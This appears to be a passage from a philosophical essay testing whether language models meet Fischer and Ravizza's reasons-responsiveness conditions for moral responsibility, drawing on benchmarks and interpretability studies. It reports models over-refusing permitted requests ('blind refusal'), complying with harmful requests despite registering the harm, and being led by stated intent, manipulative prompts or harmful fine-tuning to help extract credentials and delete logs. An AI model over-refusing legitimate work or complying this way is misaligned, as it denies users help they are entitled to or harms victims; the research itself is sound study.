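Fischer tests whether the mechanism behind an action, rather than the agent, responds to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simpler, agent-based test the most natural way to understand the theory, and explains that Fischer gave it up because of cases like Jones's. Jones would fail that test because of the device in his head, so Fischer tests the deliberation that produced his vote instead.

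McKenna argued in a 2013 chapter, "Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms", that the theory can return to agents and still accept Frankfurt's examples. On his view, we can ask how Jones himself would respond if the device were absent, just as we imagine the glass outside its cabinet. We would not need to decide whether Brown has one mechanism or two, because he is the same man either way. Carolina Sartorio also does without mechanisms. On her view, the actual causes of an action include the absence of certain reasons against it, so one cause of Jones's vote was that he lacked a good enough reason to vote for Bush.

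McKenna's proposal helps with people because we usually know who the agent is before we know how the agent's mind works, but we don't know who the agent is with a model. If the agent is the set of weights, one agent is talking to every user at once, refusing some and helping others with the same request. If it is the particular instance that answered, as timfduffy suggests, the agent exists only for the length of a conversation. It may then be unclear whether the same instance could have received a different request, since the request is part of what started it. If the agent is the ghostwriter, the company could give the role to another model and keep the same agent. If it is the whole service, judging the agent is close to judging the company.

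Each of these agents could get a different verdict on the messages, as the five mechanisms did. The ghostwriter, for example, never refuses, although the weights would produce refusals under another system prompt. If we test agents instead of mechanisms, we no longer have to decide what counts as a single mechanism, but we do have to decide what counts as a single agent, which is easy for Jones but not for a chatbot.

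### Possible scenarios when outputs are sampled

Suppose we have settled on a mechanism and send the model the same request ten times. It refuses seven times and complies three times. The user who received the frightening messages got one of the three compliant responses. The definitions depend on what the agent does in a possible scenario, but here the model seems to do two different things in the same scenario.

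If we counted every run as a separate scenario, weak reactivity would be very easy to satisfy, because it requires the agent to act differently in only one scenario. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing has about a 63 per cent chance of refusing at least once in 1,000 runs, and even if no one ever observes a refusal, there is a possible run in which it refuses. The requirement that the agent act because of the reason excludes chance refusals, but we can't tell from a single run whether a refusal happened by chance. Fischer also insists that an ability is more than a possibility. If a random process could have produced a different outcome, it doesn't follow that the agent was able to act differently.

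Variation in a model's answers also doesn't show that the model controls nothing. Philosophers who doubt that chance leaves room for control argue from variation in a similar way about people, in what is called the rollback argument. They imagine winding the universe back to the start of someone's deliberation and rerunning it several times. If she sometimes chooses differently, although everything in her mind was the same at the start, her choice can seem to be a matter of luck.

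Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, answers by changing the case of Jones. Just before Jones decides, Black tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Black leaves him alone, and if it lands tails, the device makes him vote for the other candidate. It lands heads, and Jones votes as he was going to. About half the replays would end with a different vote, yet Jones's actual deliberation is the same as it would have been without the coin. So differences between replays don't by themselves show that he lacked control.

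The answer only partly applies to language models. Black's coin is outside Jones's deliberation, but a language model's software makes a random draw for each token of the reasoning and the reply, so chance is inside the process. Fischer's case shows that variation alone doesn't rule out control. It doesn't settle whether random draws can be part of a choice, and Keshet denies that they can.

### A probabilistic reading

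The clauses fit a sampled model better if we treat the request and the mechanism together as the scenario, and use the runs to estimate what the mechanism tends to do in it. Neither Fischer nor Ravizza proposed this, but it stays close to what they wanted from the clauses. Fischer treats responsiveness as a disposition, and a disposition can be probabilistic, as when a die is biased towards six but doesn't always land on it.

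For reactivity, we compare the request with a matched request that lacks the reason to refuse:

effect of the reason = P(refuses | request with the reason) − P(refuses | matched request without it)

A mechanism is then weakly reactive if at least one reason that it recognises has a clearly positive effect. For regular receptivity, the model should be likely to recognise a fair range of reasons, including some moral ones. It should also not be much less likely to recognise a stronger reason than a weaker one of the same sort. In the ticket example, a buyer who refuses to pay $5 million in nine runs out of ten should not refuse to pay $6 million in only one run out of ten.

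Two invented models, D and E, both refuse the request to frighten the former partner in 7 runs out of 10. Model D refuses the matched request about a stage thriller in 1 run out of 10, so the effect of the reason is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Model E refuses the thriller request in 7 runs out of 10 as well, so the effect is zero, and the user's purpose does not change how often it refuses.

This reading also helps with an objection that McKenna and Russell have raised to the original theory. Under determinism, the wrongdoer would ignore the reason he actually had every time the same circumstances recurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can confirm he is reactive only by looking at reasons other than the one we blame him for ignoring. Fischer and Ravizza therefore have to claim that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. With model D, researchers can test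 the very reason it ignored when it wrote the messages, because it usually refused the same request.

The probabilistic reading raises two problems. The original clause requires only one scenario, but this reading requires us to say how large an effect must be, and the theory gives no figure. It also makes responsiveness a matter of degree, although being responsible at all, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, is all-or-nothing.

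Sampling settings create another difficulty. Suppose the first token of the reply determines whether a model refuses, and a reason raises the probability of a refusal from 0.1 to 0.4. With ordinary sampling, the effect is 0.3. If the software always picks the most probable token, and that token begins a compliant reply with or without the reason, the model never refuses and the effect is zero. We began by saying that a sampling setting should not determine whether a model is a responsible agent. To be consistent, we would have to measure the effect on the probabilities before the software picks a token. But we would then call a model reactive even though it never refuses anything under the settings its users have.

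The figures also do little to explain why this particular user got the messages. In one of the three compliant runs, the model might have written that the former partner would be terrified and then complied anyway, while in the other two it might never have considered the former partner. In a person, this would be the difference between weakness of will and a failure to notice, but the average hides it. Researchers can investigate the difference by keeping the written reasoning up to a certain point and rerunning the model from there.

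### Running the counterfactuals

Fischer says that we roll back the universe "in our imaginations". Researchers can come close to actually doing this with a language model. They can load the same weights, system prompt and settings, start a new conversation with no memory of the last one, and change a single sentence. But they need many runs to estimate how often the model refuses. Seven refusals in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 93 per cent, while 700 in 1,000 narrow the range to about 67 to 73 per cent.

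Repetition doesn't help if the changed sentence changes more than the reason. "I want to frighten my former partner" and "I need these messages for a stage thriller" differ in stated purpose, but also in length, tone and wording. A model might refuse the first because "frighten" and "former partner" often appeared together in the refusal examples it was trained on. Researchers could check this by keeping those words and removing the reason, for instance by asking for a scene in which a character says he wants to frighten his former partner. They could also keep the reason and remove the words by describing the plan in neutral language. If the model refuses to write the scene but helps with the neutrally worded plan, it has reacted to the words rather than the reason.

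Changing a sentence in the prompt may also change the mechanism, which raises the problem of Brown again. Suppose a model writes two lines of reasoning about an ordinary request, but writes two pages and refuses when the user mentions a court order. The refusal might show that the model's usual process can respond to a strong reason, or that the court order set off a different process from the one that wrote the messages. Rerunning the model can show that its behaviour changed, but researchers still have to decide whether both runs tested the same kind of mechanism.

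## Do language models recognise reasons to refuse?

In the ten-request example, Model B recognised nine reasons to refuse but acted on only one. A test of regular receptivity therefore has to measure how a model judges a request, regardless of what it then does.

Suppose a user asks for help with messages to a former partner. Researchers hold the mechanism fixed and vary whether the messages are friendly or threatening, whether the former partner has asked for no more contact, and whether the reader is an adult or a child. For each version, they record whether the model judges that there is sufficient reason to refuse. Its judgement should change when a morally relevant fact changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. The researchers then check whether its correct and incorrect judgements form an understandable pattern.

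Researchers can ask a model directly whether it has reason to refuse a request, or look for signs of that judgement in what it writes while handling the request. The two methods may give different results. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) imagines a chatbot that, when asked, correctly classifies breaking a promise as a moral matter and shaking hands with the left hand as a matter of convention. Semler argues that if the chatbot can't notice the same features during a conversation, it has moral concepts but isn't sensitive to moral considerations. This matters for refusal because a user who wants threatening messages won't ask the model to classify the request first.

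### Picking out the facts that matter

Models do well when researchers ask them directly which facts in a case are morally relevant. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes an experiment in which his lab gave models 1,000 short written cases and told them to list these facts. The researchers then added irrelevant detail to the cases, or placed them inside a chat transcript, and asked again. The new lists largely matched the originals. One very small model did worse with the extra material, so the test can detect failure, though Lazar admits that it may be so easy that it can't distinguish the better models from one another.

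Weighing the facts is harder to score. For a benchmark called MoReBench, philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for moral analyses of particular cases, and the best models met about 60 to 70 per cent of them. But nobody had measured how well people would do. Lazar and a colleague instead asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had, and scores rose as high as 89 per cent. They also found that some of the philosophers' criteria were ambiguous, and clarifying these raised the models' scores on the original task. Lazar concludes that moral reasoning about single written cases is "either solved or solvable".

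A language model may answer written cases well partly because its training data contained similar material. Semler makes this point about an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 did well on a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure moral development. The theory behind the questionnaire is popular, so the training data probably contained examples of the kind of reasoning that scores well.

Lazar adds that anyone who has summarised a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already picked out most of what matters. This seriously limits what such summaries can show about how a robot would perform in a hospital ward. It matters less for harmful requests, which reach a chatbot as text anyway. However, a user with a bad purpose has good reason to leave out the relevant facts, which the writer of a test case would want to include.

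### Noticing a reason in the middle of a request

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tests whether models notice reasons without being asked to look for them. It uses 1,290 invented requests for help with breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule is fair and the model should refuse. In the others, something undermines the rule: the body that imposed it has no authority, its content is unjust or absurd, someone applies it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. For example, a user might want to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families.

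These are mostly reasons to help, but they bear on whether a model recognises reasons to refuse. A model that refuses all rule-breaking will refuse in every control case, so it will seem to have recognised that the rule deserved respect. We can only tell whether it did by checking whether it still refuses when the rule doesn't deserve respect.

Across 18 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed in 57.5 per cent of the cases where something undermined it, but in only 4.5 per cent of the control cases. So they often noticed the relevant difference without a system prompt telling them to look for it. These figures do not show whether noticing it made the models help, which is a question about reactivity.

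The 57.5 per cent is probably too high. GPT-5.4, which was among the models tested, classified the replies, and two human reviewers who checked 200 of them found that it too often credited models with engaging with the reason. It was also not blinded to the kind of case, which may have widened the gap between the two figures. Its negative verdicts were more reliable, since the reviewers agreed with 96 per cent of them. So in about two cases in five (0.96 × 42.5 per cent), the reply showed no sign that the model had considered the reason. A model could still have registered a reason without mentioning it, and researchers look for this in its hidden states.

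Semler accepts that chatbots pick up on racist or dangerous content but denies that they recognise moral reasons as moral. On this view, ChatGPT avoids sexist text because human raters scored it badly in training, like a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. The model would produce sexist text if the raters had scored it well.

The comparison with the man works only if the model now responds to approval. Different raters would have given the model a different training history, and presumably a different kind of mechanism, but Fischer and Ravizza's test holds the mechanism fixed. It therefore asks whether the model, trained as it was, would still recognise a reason against the joke if the user made clear that everyone in the room would enjoy it. Researchers can test that, though a correct answer wouldn't show whether the model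 understands why sexism is wrong.

### Changes of wording that change no reason

A model that recognises reasons should give the same judgement when someone rephrases the question. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with human participants on this, and the models did badly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives a simple version of their test. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. Answering no to both is contradictory, because the first answer means you should stay and the second means you should leave.

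Most of the models leaned towards no in this way, unlike people. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports GPT-4o as an exception. The models also had a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing. The first study gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. Later studies with 474 and 491 participants repeated the comparison with reworded questions and with everyday conflicts from Reddit.

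Both biases complicate the study of refusals, because refusing a request means saying no and doing nothing. A model with these biases will often refuse a harmful request, and the refusal will look like recognition of a reason. A comparison with matched harmless requests would expose such a model, as it exposed Model E. Cheung and colleagues trace the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them, but the pretrained version didn't.

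Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models do not hold.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, emotionally coloured passages, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. Some questions had a clear answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on average more than 30 per cent less likely to choose the moral action in these clear-cut cases. Pleasant and neutral passages also lowered its score, so mood can't be the whole explanation. The much larger GPT-4.1 was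 less affected. The passages made no significant difference to how it judged other people's conduct, but when it chose its own action in the clear-cut cases, unpleasant passages made it somewhat less likely to choose the moral one.

Lazar's lab used the same kind of distraction in its test with 1,000 cases, and the models still listed much the same facts. This result is compatible with that of Shaw and colleagues, because Lazar's lab asked its models to name the relevant facts, while Shaw and colleagues asked theirs to choose. A model could mention the injured victim with or without the distraction and still give the injury less weight after reading about a bad smell.

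Irrelevant details influence people too. Shaw and colleagues took their idea from experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. If effects of that size ruled out regular receptivity, few people would have it. The model's lean towards no is more damaging, because it makes the model resemble the thief who cares about the shopkeeper's poverty only on Tuesdays. If an interviewer asked the model why the roommate's problem mattered under one phrasing and not the other, the interviewer would get no answer that referred to the roommate.

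### Stronger and weaker reasons

The ticket buyer who refuses a ticket at $5 million but buys one at $6 million fails because a stronger reason to refuse moves him less than a weaker one. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for this kind of failure in language models. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements describing outcomes, running from the least to the most desirable. To invent an example, a series about religious freedom might run from a state that bans all worship to one where every group worships openly.

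The researchers then asked each model to choose between one of the seven versions and an unrelated statement. They used 30 unrelated statements and put each choice to the model 20 times, reversing the order half the time. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose the version at least as often each time the version improves. The table gives the percentage of series that passed, counting each series once for each unrelated statement.

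| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Written reasoning greatly improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, made little difference to two of the others, and lowered the score of GLM-4.5. The larger GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version in both conditions.

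When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two versions from the same series, the models picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. The failures therefore look very much like the ticket case, in which the buyer can tell you that $6 million is more than $5 million but doesn't use that knowledge when he decides whether to buy.

A series fails if the model chooses a worse version 10 times out of 20 and then a better one 9 times, although such a small drop tells us little. Most of the results did rise broadly in the right direction. But a series passes if the model's choices never change, so a high score doesn't always show sensitivity to the strength of a reason. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but with reasoning on, its choices tracked the improvements to a statistically reliable degree in only 58 per cent of series, the lowest figure of any model tested.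 Unchanging choices are sometimes sensible, since saving a life should beat a small convenience however much someone improves the convenience.

With reasoning on, models passed 89 per cent of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only 43 per cent on religion and 39 per cent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people's writing contains more real disagreement about religion and freedom, and that models learn this disagreement. Lazar hypothesises that models may be coherent on matters close to the examples developers used to shape their character, and elsewhere fall back on the mix of views in their original training data. His lab has not yet tested this.

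The experiment tests preferences between outcomes, and a model might be less coherent about these than about requests, which developers have trained it heavily to handle. A more direct test would use a series of harmful requests, from messages meant to annoy a former partner to messages meant to make her fear for her life, and check whether the model ever rates the reasons to refuse as weaker when the harm is worse.

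### When a stated purpose is a reason

In the case of the frightening messages, the reason to refuse comes largely from the user's stated purpose, which the model can't check. A user may be lying when he says he is writing a stage thriller or, in principle, when he says he wants to terrify his former partner.

An unverified statement still counts as evidence if people with harmful aims are more or less likely to make it than people with harmless ones. Its weight depends on the ratio between the two probabilities:

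odds of a harmful aim after the statement = odds before × P(statement | harmful aim) ÷ P(statement | harmless aim)

An admitted bad purpose should usually be stronger evidence than a claimed good one, because a harmful user gains something by claiming a good purpose and nothing by admitting a bad one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 per cent of the people who ask for frightening messages mean to send them to a victim. If half of the harmless users and 40 per cent of the harmful ones mention a play or a story, a user who mentions one still has about an 8 per cent chance of being harmful. If 5 per cent of the harmful users openly admit their aim, and 1 in 10,000 harmless users says the same thing as a joke, a user who admits it has about a 98 per cent chance of being harmful.

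A stated bad purpose is therefore usually a strong reason to refuse, but a stated good purpose is a weak reason to comply unless something else supports it. A good purpose counts for more when it fits the rest of the request. If a user says the text is for a play, for example, the claim counts for more if they supply a plot and characters, and for less if the play includes a real person's address. A stated good purpose may also be enough when misuse of the text could do little harm. If the text would be dangerous for anyone to have, even a true statement of purpose may not be enough, because the model will give the same answer to everyone who makes the same statement.

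In one example from computer security, models gave a lot of weight to the stated purpose of a request. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes two prompts that asked for identical actions and differed only in their stated intent. Three leading models refused the first and complied with the second. The actions included extracting secret credentials and deleting the logs that would record what had happened. Experts judged that complying would carry out core steps of a theft, that the actions had limited defensive value, and that legitimate users would rarely ask for them.

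Irregular, an AI security company, concludes that refusal policies should be based on the technical content of a request, not its stated intent. That is reasonable for stolen credentials, where a good purpose is easy to claim and doesn't make the output safer. As a general rule, it would fail in our case, because a frightening speech for a play and a frightening message to a former partner can contain the same words, and a policy that ignored purpose would have to treat them alike. In the credentials case, the models mistakenly gave an easily made claim more weight than the details that counted against it. We can't tell from one pair of prompts how common that mistake is.

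Models can also err in the opposite direction. Pattison and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Sun and colleagues, in which commercial models missed changes of context that people thought made a request safe or unsafe. Lazar had more mixed results when he sought help finding people who had asked online how to get round unjust rules. OpenAI's Codex refused, while Anthropic's Claude raised concerns, which his answers settled. A mechanism that is receptive to purposes ought to behave as Claude did, although this is only one anecdote.

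### Tony and the reason he cannot see

All these tests measure whether a model recognises reasons in general. Todd and Tognazzini argue that an agent can do so and still not be responsible, because he cannot recognise the one reason that counts. In their example, Tony slaps you across the face to amuse his friend. He recognises that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap her, that Brian's pain is a reason not to slap him, and so on for everyone else but you. His mechanism does not recognise your pain as a reason not to slap you in any possible scenario.

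Intuitively, Tony isn't responsible for slapping you, since he could not have seen what was wrong with it. But the theory seems to give a wrong verdict whether or not his pattern of recognising reasons is understandable. If it is understandable, he meets the conditions for guidance control and is responsible for slapping you. If it is too strange to count as understandable, he isn't regularly receptive to reasons at all, so he isn't responsible even for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason not to.

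Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs to Fischer and Ravizza's account. The first extends to receptivity what Fischer and Ravizza already say about reactivity. They hold that anyone who can react to one reason can react to them all, and they could add that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all. Tony would then be impossible. But many critics already reject the claim about reactivity, and the claim about receptivity is harder to believe, because people seem to have blind spots.

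A more modest repair limits the claim to reasons of the same type. Suppose a friend admits that he shouldn't have broken his promise to Jim, but says he can't see how a promise to Jill was any reason to turn up. We would think that he was being obstinate, or that he had never really seen the point about Jim. On this view, nobody can see that everyone else's pain matters without seeing that yours does too. But the same problem returns if Tony can't see anyone's pain as a reason, sees every other kind of reason, and pain is the only reason against what he does.

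Todd and Tognazzini prefer a repair that requires the mechanism to be receptive to the actual reason, as well as regularly receptive and weakly reactive. There must be at least one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises it. Tony meets this condition when he slaps Jessica but not when he slaps you.

Blind spots of this kind are easier to imagine in a model than in a person. Suppose a model recognises threats, fraud and violence as reasons to refuse but has never learned that secret tracking harms anyone. A user asks how to hide a tracking device in his former partner's car, and the model explains how. The model may well be regularly receptive, since it recognises nearly every other kind of harm. The repair by types doesn't help, because the model fails to recognise this whole type of reason. If the mechanism must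 be receptive to the actual reason, the model lacks guidance control over this reply, though it may have such control when it writes threats.

Suppose another model recognises harm in English requests but misses it in Welsh ones. If its Welsh is too poor for it to work out what the user wants, its mistake is like Model B's trouble with slang, and an interviewer would understand it. But if it can translate the request perfectly, and recognises the reason to refuse as soon as it reads the translation, it is much closer to Tony, because the language of a request doesn't affect how much the victim suffers.

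In that case the repair by types gives a doubtful answer. It implies that the model could have recognised the harm in Welsh, since it recognises the same type of harm in English. We assume that a person who speaks both languages would recognise the harm in either, but a model may not if most of the examples that taught it to notice harm were in English. To find out, researchers would have to send the Welsh request many times and see whether the model ever recognised the reason.

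Some evidence suggests that language models could be like Tony, but it doesn't establish that they are. Xu, Zhu and Yan put nine models through 50,400 trials of ethical dilemmas, varying protected attributes of the people involved, and found significant biases in all nine. A model that chooses to protect one person over another may still recognise harm to both and weigh it unequally, whereas Tony doesn't recognise your pain as a reason at all.

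### How far current models meet the condition

The better current models very probably recognise some moral reasons, and in more than a few odd scenarios. The condition also requires them to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. This is harder to establish, and the answer depends on the kind of reason. The evidence is strongest for serious harm to people that the text plainly describes. Large models reliably pick out such facts, even when irrelevant material is present in most cases, and of the model preferences that researchers have measured, those about life are the most coherent. It is therefore fair to treat models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as regularly receptive, at least provisionally. Much of the evidence comes from Lazar's lab, and more independent tests would make this conclusion more secure.

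The case that models recognise reasons is weaker when the reasons concern personal freedom, religion, or why a rule may not deserve obedience. Models recognise these often enough to show some receptivity, but they also miss them in ways that are hard to explain. The case is weaker still when the user hides a bad purpose behind a plausible one, because the model must then infer the reason from details that don't fit the stated purpose.

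An engineer might explain many of the misses by gaps in the training data, but that wouldn't make the pattern understandable in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. Their interviewer looks for an explanation in terms of the agent's own values and beliefs. Similarly, a brain scan might reveal exactly why Tony can't see that your pain matters without making his pattern any more understandable in that sense.

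Whether a model can recognise a kind of reason also doesn't settle whether it is responsible for a particular reply. If Todd and Tognazzini are right, the model that wrote the frightening messages is responsible only if it could recognise the reason to refuse in that very request. Their condition is met if the model recognises the reason in just one possible scenario, which is again too easy because models sample their replies. On the probabilistic reading, the model must be reasonably likely to recognise the reason on each run. Here the user states the aim plainly and the harm is familiar, so we should expect a capable model to recognise the reason in most runs, including many where it still writes the messages.

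## Do language models act on the reasons they recognise?

Suppose two models write the frightening messages, one without registering that they would harm the former partner and the other despite registering it. The user gets the same text from both, but on Fischer and Ravizza's theory the models have failed in different ways. The first is like Tony, who can't see your pain as a reason. Only the second model's failure is a failure to react, like the weak-willed shoplifter's.

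As Semler's chatbot illustrated, a model's answers to direct questions don't establish what it recognises while handling a request. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of recognition in the model's hidden states as it processes the request.

### Harmfulness and refusal in the hidden states

Zhao and colleagues read the hidden states of three open chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, at two points: the last token of the user's message and the last token of the template markers that follow it, just before the reply begins. The models refused fewer harmful requests when the researchers removed those markers, which suggested that a model might represent the request's harmfulness at the first point but determine whether to refuse only at the second.

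At each point, and at each layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it accepted. They could then check which average a new request was closer to:

score = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless requests)

Here h is the new request's hidden state, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A positive score means the request is closer to the refused harmful ones.

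In those two groups, harm and refusal always go together, so a positive score could reflect either. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", an ordinary technique in financial trading.

At the end of the user's words, the requests that the model wrongly accepted or refused mostly grouped by whether they were harmful. Harmful requests that it went on to accept were closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the markers, requests grouped instead by whether the model was about to accept or refuse them. This happened in all three models, though in Llama 2 the signs of refusal appeared only in the later layers.

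These models' internal representations of harm and refusal usually occur together. But many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted still had positive harmfulness scores. If that score measures recognition, Llama 2 often recognised that a request was harmful and complied anyway.

### Changing the hidden states

A score can go along with harm without playing any part in what the model does. To test whether it does play a part, Zhao and colleagues turned the averages into directions that they could add to the hidden states:

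harmfulness direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

refusal direction = average for refused requests − average for accepted requests

The harmfulness direction came from the end of the user's words and the refusal direction from the end of the markers. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the hidden states of requests the model refused had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction, and those of requests it accepted averaged −0.14.

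Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94 per cent of the time at the best layer, and the refusal direction 100 per cent. In Llama 2 and Qwen 2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

Both directions can produce refusals, so this doesn't show that they do different things. The researchers therefore designed a task in which recognising harm should make the model say yes. After each request they added a question, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For example, if the request is about how to kill the lights in a room, the model should normally answer "No". A direction that makes the model treat the request as harmful should change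 the answer to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model more likely to refuse should leave it at "No".

Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests moved the answers towards "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

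The comparison wasn't perfectly matched. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to the whole input, including the markers just before the answer. Adding it there may simply have pushed the model towards the word "No". That fits the claim that the refusal direction doesn't represent harm, but it makes the contrast between the two directions slightly less clear than it looks.

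The experiment still gives better evidence of recognition than the scores alone. The harmfulness direction changes how the model answers a question about harm, so the model can use whatever the direction represents.

### How often do recognition and refusal come apart?

Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness score as a detector that labels a request harmful if its average score across the layers is positive. They tested it on each model's mistakes. The table gives the percentage of requests that the detector labelled harmful.

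| Model | Harmful requests the model accepted | Harmless requests the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 54.6 | 8.4 |

Llama 2 seems to have recognised the harm in nearly all the harmful requests it accepted. For the other two models, more than 40 per cent of these requests fell on the harmless side, so many of their mistakes may have been failures to recognise harm. The study therefore does not show that models generally recognise a request as harmful when they comply with it.

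The detector picked up a real difference in Qwen 2, even though the figure of 54.6 per cent is close to chance. Random guessing would also have put about half of the refused harmless requests on the harmful side, and the detector put only 8.4 per cent of them there. The difference may not have been purely one of harm, however. The researchers drew the refused harmless requests from the same collection as some of the accepted ones that defined the harmless average, and the harmful requests overlapped in a similar way. Requests from one collection tend to resemble each other in style, which could partly explain how the detector separated them.

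Manipulative prompts can cause either kind of failure. Some of the prompts the researchers tried reduced the signs of refusal while the harmfulness score stayed high. Others sometimes led the model to represent a harmful request as harmless, in which case the model is more like someone who has been deceived.

Further training left recognition largely in place. The researchers trained copies of a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The copies began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed. The copy in our earlier example, trained to write threats, may therefore still register that threats are harmful. If so, the training has changed how the copy acts on that reason, and Judith, with her implanted desire to be violent, is a better comparison than Tony.

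### Why a direction may not amount to recognising a reason

Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness score the model's "belief" about harm. They define it by which group of requests a hidden state is closer to, so "belief" means much less here than it ordinarily does. A smoke detector also has an internal state that differs between smoky and clear air, but nobody thinks it recognises a reason to leave the building.

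The harmfulness direction does more than that, since it affects how the model answers a question. But recognising a reason means seeing that a particular fact counts against a particular action. In our case the fact is that the former partner would be afraid. We can't tell from a high score who would be harmed or how, or whether the harm is serious enough to outweigh the user's interest in getting help. A surgeon's description of an operation and a plan for an assault might both score highly, although only the plan gives a model sufficient reason to refuse.

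Some evidence suggests that the models represent more than harm in general. When the researchers computed a separate harmfulness direction for each kind of risk, the directions differed; in Qwen 2, the one for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the others. The researchers then subtracted different directions while asking Qwen 2 whether harmful requests of this kind were harmful. Subtracting the matching direction made the model answer "No" every time, but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so only 32 per cent of the time. Subtracting the direction for adult content worked as well as subtracting the matching one, which is hard to explain if each direction represents a distinct moral reason.

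The detector also did badly on unfamiliar material. On a set of hateful passages, the version built on Qwen 2 caught 39.5 per cent, and it rated an antisemitic conspiracy theory among the least harmful. Most of these passages were comments rather than clear requests, so they differed from the examples that had defined the two averages. After the researchers added a small number of similar examples, it caught 91.9 per cent. So the hidden states already contained the relevant information, but the original detector had failed to pick it up.

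When the model accepted a harmful request that the detector classified as harmless, the model may have failed to register the harm, or it may have represented it in a way the detector couldn't pick up. The table is therefore better evidence that models sometimes register harm and still comply than of how often they fail to register it.

The paper describes its work as an existence proof and warns that the results may not carry over to larger models. The models it studied are far smaller than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, whose receptivity we considered in the last section. Larger models may connect harm and refusal more closely, or represent both in ways too complicated for a single direction to capture.

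### Refusing when there is reason to help

A model that refused everything would refuse every harmful request, so we also need to measure over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses requests that there is no sufficient reason to refuse.

Some over-refusals seem to be responses to words such as "sever" and "strangle", which often appear in violent requests. When a user asked Llama 3 for the easiest way to sever his employment with a company, the model said it couldn't explain how to do that, then suggested that he talk to a career counsellor if he was thinking of leaving his job. It had evidently understood what he meant but refused anyway. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the refused requests of this sort mostly registered as harmless.

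Much larger models over-refuse in a different way. Among the 1,290 requests for help with breaking rules mentioned in the last section, Pattison and colleagues found that models refused 75.4 per cent of those in which something undermined the rule. The models refused even when helping raised no separate safety concern. Pattison and colleagues call this blind refusal, because the models refuse without regard to whether the rule is defensible.

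Here the roles of the two responses are reversed, since the model refuses although it has sufficient reason to help. The models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5 per cent of these cases and refused in 75.4 per cent, so they did both in at least 32.9 per cent (57.5 + 75.4 − 100). This means that at least 57 per cent (32.9 ÷ 57.5) of the replies that discussed the problem with the rule still refused, and the true share could be a good deal higher.

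The same figures put an upper limit on how much the reasons to help affected refusals. The refusal rate in the control cases, where the rule is fair, cannot exceed 100 per cent, so if the two sets of cases are otherwise comparable, the problem with the rule lowered the rate by at most 24.6 percentage points. By comparison, Model D's refusal rate in our earlier example shifted by 60 points when the user's purpose changed.

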